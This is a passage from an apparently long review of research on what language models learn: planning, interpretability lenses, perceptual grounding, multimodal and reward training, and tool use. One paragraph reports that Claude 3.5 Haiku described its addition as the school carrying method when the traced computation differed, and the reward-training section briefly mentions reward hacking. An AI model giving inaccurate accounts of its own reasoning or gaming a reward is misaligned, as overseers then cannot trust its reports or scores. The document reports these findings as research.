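The same study examined rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

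In this case, a planned word several tokens ahead influenced the words leading up to it, and changing the planned word changed the line. This matters because many people take "next-word predictor" to mean that a model chooses each word without regard to what comes later. The rules of probability allow a model to plan, but they don't show that any model does. The finding also fits the experiments on belief states, in which small networks represented information that would matter only for later tokens.

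The poems show a model planning over one line, in a form where the end of the line is unusually predictable. This isn't evidence that a model plans an essay or keeps a goal for hours. The model still produced the couplet one token at a time, so that description of the process holds, but the finding contradicts the common assumption that a model working this way doesn't plan ahead.

Keller and Eisenmann cite work on tracing as evidence that language models contain circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning, but they also say that researchers are still far from explaining all of the models' behaviour. Anthropic's researchers reported that their own method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also took the model's attention patterns as given, so their diagrams could not explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Prakash and colleagues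 examined that part of the computation.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for concepts that a model could report even if it isn't about to mention them. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity in a given layer tends to make the model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

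J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activity in layer ℓ at token t, and h(final, t′) is that in the last layer at the same or a later token t′. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(ℓ, t) would change h(final, t′). The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts so that J would capture a general tendency rather than the effect in one context. Multiplying a model's current activity by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

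In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" scored highly on the lens, and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new item from outside the model's ten most probable answers into the top five 88% of the time.

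Some effect was expected, because the researchers had selected these patterns for their influence on words. In a more informative second experiment, they split the model's full pattern for a concept into the part that the lens patterns could account for, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Exchanging the small part succeeded 59% of the time. Exchanging the remainder, scaled to the same size, succeeded 5% of the time, and never when they also prevented it from reactivating the lens patterns. So a model's ability to name a concept depends on a small part of its activity about that concept. This comparison also somewhat favours the small part, because the remainder excludes the patterns best suited to producing words.

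In another experiment, the researchers told the model to evaluate 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed words such as "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. It showed the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few layers. The model was doing a calculation unrelated to the next token, and the answer did not appear in its output. Without such an instruction, the target concept almost never appeared on the lens.

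The lens also showed that a model may use a property without having the word for it ready. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When asked to continue the passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" appeared among the lens's top words only when the model was asked for the next word's part of speech. When the lens patterns were suppressed, models could still write fluently and draw many simple inferences, but they did worse at more complex internal reasoning. Models therefore seem to do a lot of competent prediction without these reportable concepts.

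The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once and can be reported. Gurnee and colleagues found several of these functions in Claude but not the theory's full architecture, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. The lens in its basic form finds only concepts that a single token can name, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers.

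The first outside responses are closer to commentary than to replication. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that they exchanged several rounds of questions with the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to those questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model and says the results neither establish subjective experience in Claude nor rule it out.

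### Arithmetic from many small rules

Some computations look much less like a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama 3 8B and other models solve simple sums. They found a small set of neurons (individual units of the network) that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and make certain answers more probable. For example, given "48 + 37 =", one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another might favour answers that end in 5, so together they favour 85. Disabling the neurons relevant to a sum made the model more likely to get it wrong, which indicates that they help produce the answer.

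The Anthropic study found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation evidently came from what people write about addition rather than from the computation the researchers had traced.

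These models' approach to addition lies between memorizing sums and learning the school method of adding and carrying. Their rules work for sums they have not memorized, and deal with the sizes and digits of numbers rather than which words follow which. The rules are still heuristics, since no single one represents addition as a whole. A collection of them could fail on numbers outside the ranges it covers, while a person using the school method would only need more time. Training can produce a more general method, as it did in the small network that added with remainders, but that network had only one task.

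Beckmann and Queloz accept that crude and sophisticated mechanisms coexist in one model, and suggest asking which of them performs a given task. On this view, a model can do arithmetic with patchy heuristics and still reach Austin in two steps. Even in the Dallas example, the model had a direct association from Dallas to Austin alongside the route through Texas.

### How interventions can mislead

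An intervention can change a model's output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this in 2024 for experiments that alter only some directions in a model's activity. Suppose two numbers, u and v, describe the activity at some token. The value of u is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, but nothing later in the network uses u. Changing v would affect the verb, but v is always 0.

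Suppose a researcher suspects that the combined direction u + v encodes number, and copies only that combination from a plural sentence into a singular one. The activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verb changes because the intervention has set v to 1, a value it has in neither sentence. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the model uses u + v to represent number.

Copying the whole activity, (1, 0), would have left v at 0 and the verb unchanged. This is a reason to trust the main results of Prakash and colleagues, who got the same pattern whether they copied the full activity at a token or only selected directions. Their method still mixes activity from two stories in a way that no real text would. But an arbitrary disruption would be unlikely to yield "beer" so consistently when it was the answer to neither story.

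Interventions can also miss information that a model uses. If a network keeps the same information in several places, or recomputes it later as Othello-GPT does, changing one copy may have little effect. Researchers may therefore have failed to shift GPT-OSS-20B's answer to the car wash question because the model ignored the condition, or because they changed the wrong activity.

The choice of components also affects the result. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, discuss "feature splitting", in which a method finds a single feature in a model under one setting and several narrower ones under another. Some researchers treat this as a sign that the true set of features remains undiscovered. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single true set, since biologists also describe the same organism in terms of organs, cells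 or molecules, depending on what they want to explain. If they are right, a diagram of features can be a good explanation without being the only correct one, but it should still predict the results of new interventions.

Most of these studies also used tasks that models do well. Prakash and colleagues traced only stories that the model had answered correctly, and wrote their own because most existing tests were too hard for models. Their results therefore explain little about why a model fails. Williams and colleagues recommend using careful tests of behaviour, especially of where models fail, to decide which mechanisms to look for. For example, when the belief stories had three characters instead of two, all three models still answered the basic questions, but none could reliably take account of who saw whom. Prakash and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B used the same lookbacks to answer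 the basic questions, but they did not trace what went wrong on the questions that depended on who saw whom.

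## Knowledge of the senses, with and without images

A model can learn from text that Dallas is in Texas because people write such facts down. They have less reason to write that orange looks more like red than like blue, since nearly every reader can see it. If the octopus argument is right that text lacks the link between words and the world, the gap should be clearest for colours, smells and movements. Many models now also learn from images, so researchers can study what text alone leaves out.

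### Colour words in models that have never seen colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in text-only models with CIELAB, a colour space with coordinates for lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. The distance between two colours in CIELAB corresponds to how different they look to people. The researchers located each of 18 common colour words in this space by averaging the colour samples that 51 people gave that name. They then put every word into the same sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and checked whether words that produced similar activity inside a model named similar colours.

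They measured the match with Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

The best layer of BERT scored 0.24, which means it agreed with human colour space in about 62% of comparisons, such as whether red is closer to orange or to purple. Chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours and was weaker in smaller versions of BERT.

Bowman summarized this work as showing that models' representations closely mirror human colour perception. That seems too strong for a result of 62%. Much simpler methods also came close to the language models. fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and a table of which words occur within three words of each colour word scored 0.17. BERT averaged 0.19 across its layers. The language models had a clearer but modest advantage when the researchers fitted a linear map from activity to colour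 coordinates.

Text contains information about how colours look, but a learner needs little more than word statistics to pick up much of it. Abdou and colleagues found some clues about where this information comes from. Colour words that describe many different things matched colour space better, while those that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", matched it worse. They also point out that people born blind have a good understanding of which colours are similar without having seen them.

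### Showing a text model which way is north

Unlike BERT and the other language models in that study, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are next-token predictors. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested them in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They represented each direction by the position of a single 1 in a small grid of zeros. For colours, they used RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so that (255, 0, 0) is red. The prompt included examples of some concepts, such as north and east, and the model then had to name others, such as south and west.

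The web contains many lists of colour codes, so a model could have memorized the answers. To control for this, the researchers also rotated each world. Someone wrongly told that east is "north" can still work out that west must be "south". Similarly, a model that has learned how the words relate to each other should do equally well in a rotated world, but should fail in one where the researchers assign the names at random. The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was correct for concepts missing from the prompt.

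| | True world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among the relevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left and similar terms | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so memorized codes can't explain its success. The largest GPT-2 model did little or no better than guessing on directions. But GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, and the scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red".

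The experiment suggests that a model that can't tell "left" from "right" using text alone may need only a few examples to learn a whole set of directions. Patel and Pavlick suggest that developers could connect text models to the world this way. However, the worlds in their experiment consisted of digits, so the model was still connecting symbols with other symbols.

In a more vivid example, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked a private version of GPT-4, trained without visual information, to write graphics code that draws a unicorn. Bowman wrote that the drawings appeared to improve as training went on, but warned that the example might be cherry-picked. Placing a horn on a head requires some information about how the parts of an animal fit together. But the training text may well have contained code for drawing animals, and one example doesn't show how often the model would succeed with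 a less familiar object.

### Rating a flower by its smell

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They used existing human ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the concept through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of different body parts. For example, people rated how much they experience a flower by smelling and how much by using their torso.

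Four models received nearly the same instructions as the human raters. For each scale, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people with how well people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| | Trained on images | Other qualities | Senses | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
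| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | no | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The match was weakest for senses and actions, as we would expect if text leaves out bodily experience. Xu and colleagues add that people may write less about which muscles they use. If so, models would have trouble with actions partly because they have little text about them, as well as because they lack a body.

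They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales related to vision. How strongly a scale was related to vision in the human ratings explained 70% of the variation in improvement between these two models, and 26% between PaLM and Gemini. This suggests that images helped, but the researchers couldn't isolate the effect because they had too little information about how the companies trained the models. GPT-4 also nearly closed a large gap with people on taste, although human ratings of taste and vision are unrelated. Images are unlikely to explain that, so other differences between the models probably helped too.

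A low match may also come partly from how models use the rating scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, studied GPT-4o-mini, a model that accepts images. Its ratings of how visual a concept is correlated at −0.08 with people's, so image training had evidently not been enough. They then trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on another 1,572. The match between the model's arrangement of concepts and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. Training on Dutch ratings instead of English ones raised it to 0.58.

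This further training consisted of ratings, not sensory experience, so to rate the test words correctly, the model must have drawn largely on what it had already learned about them. But its ratings improved much less when the researchers trained it on questions and answers instead. They describe the change as a reorganization of the model's representations, but they measured only its ratings, so the model may mainly have learned how people use this kind of scale.

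*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar mismatch when 21 models listed properties of abstract concepts. Their answers differed consistently from those people gave psychologists in the same task. Yet the paper also found features related to the senses, internal states and social life inside Gemma, a family of open models. A model may therefore have information about such experiences but not use it as a person would.

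### How an image enters a language model

A language model converts each text token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A multimodal model does something similar with an image. In a common design, it divides the image into small squares called patches. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, this gives 196 patches, each described by 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The simplest way to convert a patch p into a vector v is

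v = Wp

where W is a table of weights learned in training. The vectors for the patches have the same length as those for text tokens, so the model can process both in one sequence and use attention to combine, say, the word "dog" in a question with the patches that show the dog. Other designs first pass the image through a separate network trained on vision, then convert its output into vectors that the language model can use.

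"Word predictor" is inaccurate for a model that takes in images as well as text, because much of what it processes isn't words. "Token predictor" may still describe its output. The model in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) receives images and text, but its training loss covers only the text tokens, so it still learns to predict the next token, with the images as part of the context.

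Some models also produce images, and the label fits only some of them. Chameleon, a 2024 model, represents images as discrete tokens, much like words in a vocabulary. Transfusion, from the same year, predicts text tokens but generates images by diffusion, a method that gradually turns random noise into a picture, so even "token predictor" describes only part of the system.

### The same training with the pictures removed

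A model trained on images has usually been trained on their captions too, so comparing it with a text-only model doesn't isolate the effect of the images. *More Than Seeing* solves this problem with pairs of models that had the same design and received the same text in the same order. One model in each pair also received images, while the other received the same meaningless vector in place of every image patch. The researchers trained pairs at six sizes, on up to 325 billion tokens and patches.

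On ordinary text, the two models in each pair predicted almost equally well, with losses that differed by no more than about 0.13%. Images helped only with text that accompanied them. The researchers measured the benefit as

gap = (loss without images − loss with images) / loss with images

The gap grew from about 3.6% to 8.1% as computation increased. According to the fitted curve, ten times as much computation makes the gap about 1.8 times as large.

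The researchers then tested spatial reasoning with text-only questions. The largest model trained with images scored 44.3%, against 39.9% for the matching model trained without them. Scale made a much larger difference, since the smallest pair scored about 15%. The models therefore learned most of the spatial ability these tests measure from text. Images helped most consistently on tasks that require keeping track of an arrangement, such as following a route.

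In one of these tasks, the model had to plan how to stack blocks. The version trained with images solved 27.6% of the problems, and the version trained without them solved 21.0%. But the version trained with images broke the rules more often, frequently by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it, so the images had evidently not taught it that this is impossible. The researchers trained only one pair of models at each size, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

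This is better evidence than a comparison of commercial models because only the images differed. It also agrees with *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), which tested whether models recognize sensory contrasts between words. Models trained with images did no better than the corresponding text-only models, and sometimes worse. The best score, 72.2%, came from BERT. Most models had more trouble with visual words than with words about other senses, even when trained with images.

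### Whether pictures and text lead to the same representations

If text contains much of the information in pictures, a text-only model and a vision model might represent the world in similar ways. Merullo and colleagues (2022) found a direct sign of this in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They trained a single linear map to turn a vision model's output into input for a text-only language model, leaving both models unchanged. The language model could then caption images competitively. Such a simple map could hardly have taught it what a dog is, so it must have used concepts from its text training. This is one way a multimodal model can gain visual abilities from text training.

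In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. As *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts, they found that more capable language models were more similar to large vision models. Researchers can test this with captioned pictures. They give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, then find each item's k nearest neighbours in both:

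similarity = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If a photo of a sheep and its caption share 3 of their 10 nearest neighbours, that item scores 0.3. The score depends on whether the two models group the same items together, not on whether they use the same numbers to represent them.

Later tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model are still much less alike than two models of the same kind. Network size can also distort the measurements, and raw scores can mislead. On another similarity measure, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports 0.864 for language models with random weights and only 0.612 for trained ones, so a large part of the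 similarity came from their shared design.

Even real convergence would not show what the models represent. If two models both grouped sheep with distant white dogs, their groupings would match, but neither would have a representation of sheep alone. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this kind of objection and argues that researchers should look at what models do with their representations.

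*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an intervention that goes some way towards this. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to find, for each word, the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then looked for a rotation R such that

v(vision) ≈ R v(text)

A rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so it can match the two sets of vectors only if they already have nearly the same shape. The researchers fitted R on some of the words. When they rotated a word's vector from a text-only model and added it to a vision–language model's internal representation of one region of an image, the model's output placed the object named by the word in that region and nowhere else.

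This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because a vector learned from text alone changed a vision–language model's description of its visual input as predicted. However, vision–language models also learn from text, so some of the agreement may come from that shared source. Repeating the experiment with a system that had never learned from words would be a better test, but that system could not name what it detected.

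### Answering without looking

A model can score well on questions about images without using the images. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana even without the picture. *More Than Seeing* suggests that this may be common. In its paired models, removing the images raised the loss on the accompanying text by at most about 8%, so most of what made that text predictable was in the text itself.

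Researchers can check whether a benchmark tests the use of images by asking the same questions with the images removed. In 2024, Lin Chen and colleagues reported that Gemini Pro, without seeing any images, correctly answered 42.9% of MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, which was well above chance. A score on such a benchmark means little unless researchers also report the score without images. Developers have the same problem with training data. VisNec, a method from 2026, selects training examples for which the image matters by comparing a model's loss with and without it.

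Vision–language models have shown surprising weaknesses on tests where background knowledge doesn't help. Also in 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked leading models to count how often two lines cross or say whether two circles overlap. The models often failed at these tasks, which people find trivial. The shapes were arbitrary, so the models had to get the answers from the images. Newer models have since replaced all those in these two studies, so the scores are out of date, but the newer models still need to be tested without images as a control.

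### What the senses reveal about other minds

The same distinction between seeing and guessing applies to theory-of-mind tests. In text-only false-belief tests, the story often states who saw what, but with a video, a model has to work this out from where people are and what they do. Jin and colleagues built a video test in 2024 showing people looking for things at home, and concluded that the multimodal models of the time lacked a robust theory of mind.

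*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability using only text. Its 2,415 items describe what a character sees, hears, touches, smells, tastes or feels in their own body, and the model must judge whether this is enough to change the character's mind. In one example, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton may have nothing to do with her drink.

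In 86.1% of cases, the best of 18 models correctly judged whether the character should change their mind, compared with 94.3% for three graduate students. When the models had to choose what the character would believe afterwards, the best score was 75.4%, compared with 93.8% for the students. Models often treated a noticeable clue as enough to change the character's belief when it was not. Some of these cases are debatable, since the carton could reasonably make Noor less sure about the oat milk, but the benchmark counts only a definite change of belief.

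MuSeToM describes every sensation in words, so its results show what models have learned about the senses as sources of evidence, not whether they can use sensory input themselves. Some of the models' mistakes have little to do with missing sensory experience. A model that has never tasted almonds can still learn from text that a carton on the counter doesn't prove what is in the cup.

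## Training by reward and the use of tools

Reinforcement learning changes a model's training objective, whereas a model that reads images can still be trained only to predict the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, without comparing the answer with a correct next token. Nearly every chat model in wide use has had such training, so developers did not train these models only to predict the next word.

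### Rewards from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback became widely known through ChatGPT and its predecessor InstructGPT. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), explains that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

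They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number r. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the probability that a person prefers the first:

p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point more than another should therefore win about 73% of comparisons. The researchers then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

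E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

- x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model writes, and r(x, y) is the reward for the whole answer.
- E means the average over many prompts and answers.
- π stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to answers, and π_ref for those of the model at the start of this training.
- D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. It is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the answers that the model now writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
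- β sets how much each unit of drift costs.

The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates what people want. Training a model to maximize its scores without limit could produce answers that the reward model overrates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on such failures, notes that some developers have recently left the penalty out.

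Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This shows how much the training objective matters to users, though it doesn't mean the small model knew more. Reward training also made the models worse at some standard language benchmarks. To reduce this decline, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, so next-token prediction remained part of the training.

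### One question, two objectives

Suppose 70% of the web pages that answer the question "Can you see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" say "Yes", which is wrong, and 30% say "No". A model gets the lowest average pretraining loss on these pages, 0.61 nats, by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7. It should do so even if it has learned that the correct answer is "No", because it is trained to match what people write.

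Suppose training rewards "No" with 1 point and "Yes" with 0, and β is 0.5. The table shows the objective for three versions of the model.

| Probability of "No" | Average reward | Penalty | Objective | Loss on the web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (start) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | infinite |

The best model under this objective gives "No" a probability of 0.76. It is right more often than the base model but considerably worse at predicting the web pages. With a smaller β, this probability would be closer to 1.

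This example assumes that true answers earn more reward. With human feedback, the answers that raters prefer earn more reward, so if the raters believed the myth too, training could make "Yes" even more likely.

A sceptic might object that the update itself still looks like next-token training. The program takes an answer that the model wrote and adjusts the weights to make each of its tokens more or less probable, by

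A × ∇ ln π(y|x)

Here ∇ ln π(y|x) is the change in the weights that would most increase the answer's probability, and A, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse than expected the answer scored. If A were always 1, this would be the pretraining update with the model's own answer as the text to predict. These updates would cancel out on average, because the model's probabilities already match the distribution its answers are drawn from. The model learns only because some answers score higher than others. When A is negative, the update makes the answer less likely, which the pretraining loss cannot do directly.

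### Rewards from answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program instead of a reward model. The program compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

In a common method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the advantage of attempt i is

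A_i = (r_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program scores only the result, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by good reasoning.

Lambert considers DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, the most clearly documented example of how developers train a reasoning model. DeepSeek had first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying this kind of reinforcement learning directly to a base model. It then built R1 in four stages:

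1. It trained the base model to imitate a filtered set of worked solutions from R1-Zero.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems until the model's benchmark results levelled off.
3. It sampled new answers from this model, kept the good ones, and used about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them general requests, for another round of imitation.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, with checkable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

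The two imitation stages use the next-token loss, but much of the text that R1 learned to predict in them came from a model trained by reward, and DeepSeek selected it for quality. It would be misleading to call R1 a model of how people write on the web, or to say that reward training alone produced it.

### New abilities or old ones brought out

Reward training clearly improves scores in mathematics and code, but it is less clear whether it gives a model abilities that the base model lacked. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reward training mostly makes the model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce.

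Their evidence relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Imagine a test with only two problems, and a model that training makes much better at one and unable to solve the other:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
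|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more problems when each model gets 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, code and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its reward-trained version at 128 attempts. In one of their training runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They also found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems.

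Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result in this comparison. A distilled model beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Since distillation uses the next-token loss, predicting the stronger model's text seems to have taught the small model more new reasoning than reward did.

One objection is that a model given enough attempts can solve a problem by luck. *Beyond Pass@k*, an October 2025 critique, notes that this is especially likely when the answers are numbers. On AIME, an American mathematics contest that Yue and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The critique proposes counting only problems that a model solves with a stated reliability. If that were at least 90% of attempts in the example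 above, the base model would score 0% and the trained model 50%.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. They found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems from a school mathematics set and 5 of the 6 from AIME. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

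*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a reply from February 2026, argues that reward training can create new abilities by improving simple skills that a model then combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 60% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so the complete solution is practically out of its reach. If training on easier problems raised the success rate per step to 95%, the model would solve it 36% of the time.

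One reason standard methods have trouble going further is that a model learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt. Cai, Fang and colleagues explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero. They therefore searched for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. But the new solutions may have come from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone can add them.

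*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, a July 2026 analysis, focuses on the losses and traces them to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training can eliminate solutions to these problems that the base model would have found with repeated attempts. The paper proposes a way to preserve those solutions but doesn't claim to discover new ones.

The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view of the training they tested, which used models of at most 32 billion parameters and single answers without tools. They left open whether much more training would change the result, and Lambert reports that developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning rapidly. Whether a solution is "already in the base model" is also a matter of degree, since a base model gives every possible text some probability. A solution that appears once in 256 attempts, with nothing to mark it as correct,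 is hardly available to someone who needs a correct answer.

Neither view of reward training supports the argument that language models can't reason because they only predict words. If reward training mainly brings out abilities the base model already had, the base model must have learned to produce valid solutions to hard problems from next-token prediction. If it adds new abilities, the models people use have learned from more than prediction.

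### Calling a tool and reading the result

Reward training can teach a model to use information better, but it can't tell the model whether tomorrow's train is running. For that, developers connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. The model works with them in a loop:

1. It writes a request in an agreed format, for instance the name of a timetable service and a train number.
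2. A separate program recognizes the request, carries it out, and adds the result to the text.
3. The model reads the longer text and writes the next request or the final answer.

With the tool, the model's answer can depend on a fact that did not exist when training ended, whereas without it the model could only produce a plausible departure time. Tools also change Bender and Koller's example of a model that has seen a lot of Java code but never what the code does. Such a model would have to guess a program's output, but a model with the right tool can run the program and read the output. This doesn't settle whether the model understands the program, but it does mean that the model's text can depend on what the program does.

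*Toolformer*, by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), used next-token prediction itself to decide which tool calls were worth learning. The researchers had a language model insert possible calls into ordinary text, ran them, and kept a call only if

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ τ

The loss is the usual next-token loss on the words that follow, and τ is the minimum improvement needed to keep a call. For the loss without the result, Toolformer uses the lower of two values, one with no call and one with a call that returns nothing. One of its examples states that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.05 unaided and 0.8 with a calculator's result in the text. The loss on that token falls from 3.00 to 0.22 nats, so the call is probably worth keeping.

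The researchers then trained the model on the text with the useful calls left in, again with the next-token loss. It learned when to call a calculator or a search tool without being rewarded for correct answers. In Toolformer, a pure next-token objective therefore produced a system that does more than continue text from memory. However, the researchers handled each call separately, so the model did not learn to feed one tool's result into another. Reinforcement learning can teach such sequences by rewarding the model when the whole task succeeds.

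### From the next token to the next state

A system that acts step by step benefits from knowing what its actions will do. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, shows how next-token prediction could teach this as well. If o is what the system observes, a is its action, h is everything that has happened so far and g is the task, then

p(a, next o | h, g) = p(a | h, g) × p(next o | h, a, g)

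The first factor describes how to act, and the second describes what will happen as a result. A model trained to predict records of actions and their results learns both with the same loss. Zhu cautions that a model can predict plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action will do.

Li, Wang and colleagues (December 2025) tested the second factor by training two small base models to act as an environment. Given the history and an agent's latest action, such as opening a drawer, each model had to predict the environment's reply and whether the task was complete. The researchers used five text-based environments and, for most of them, tens of thousands of records of GPT-4o performing tasks. The table shows how often the prediction matched the true reply exactly.

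| | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
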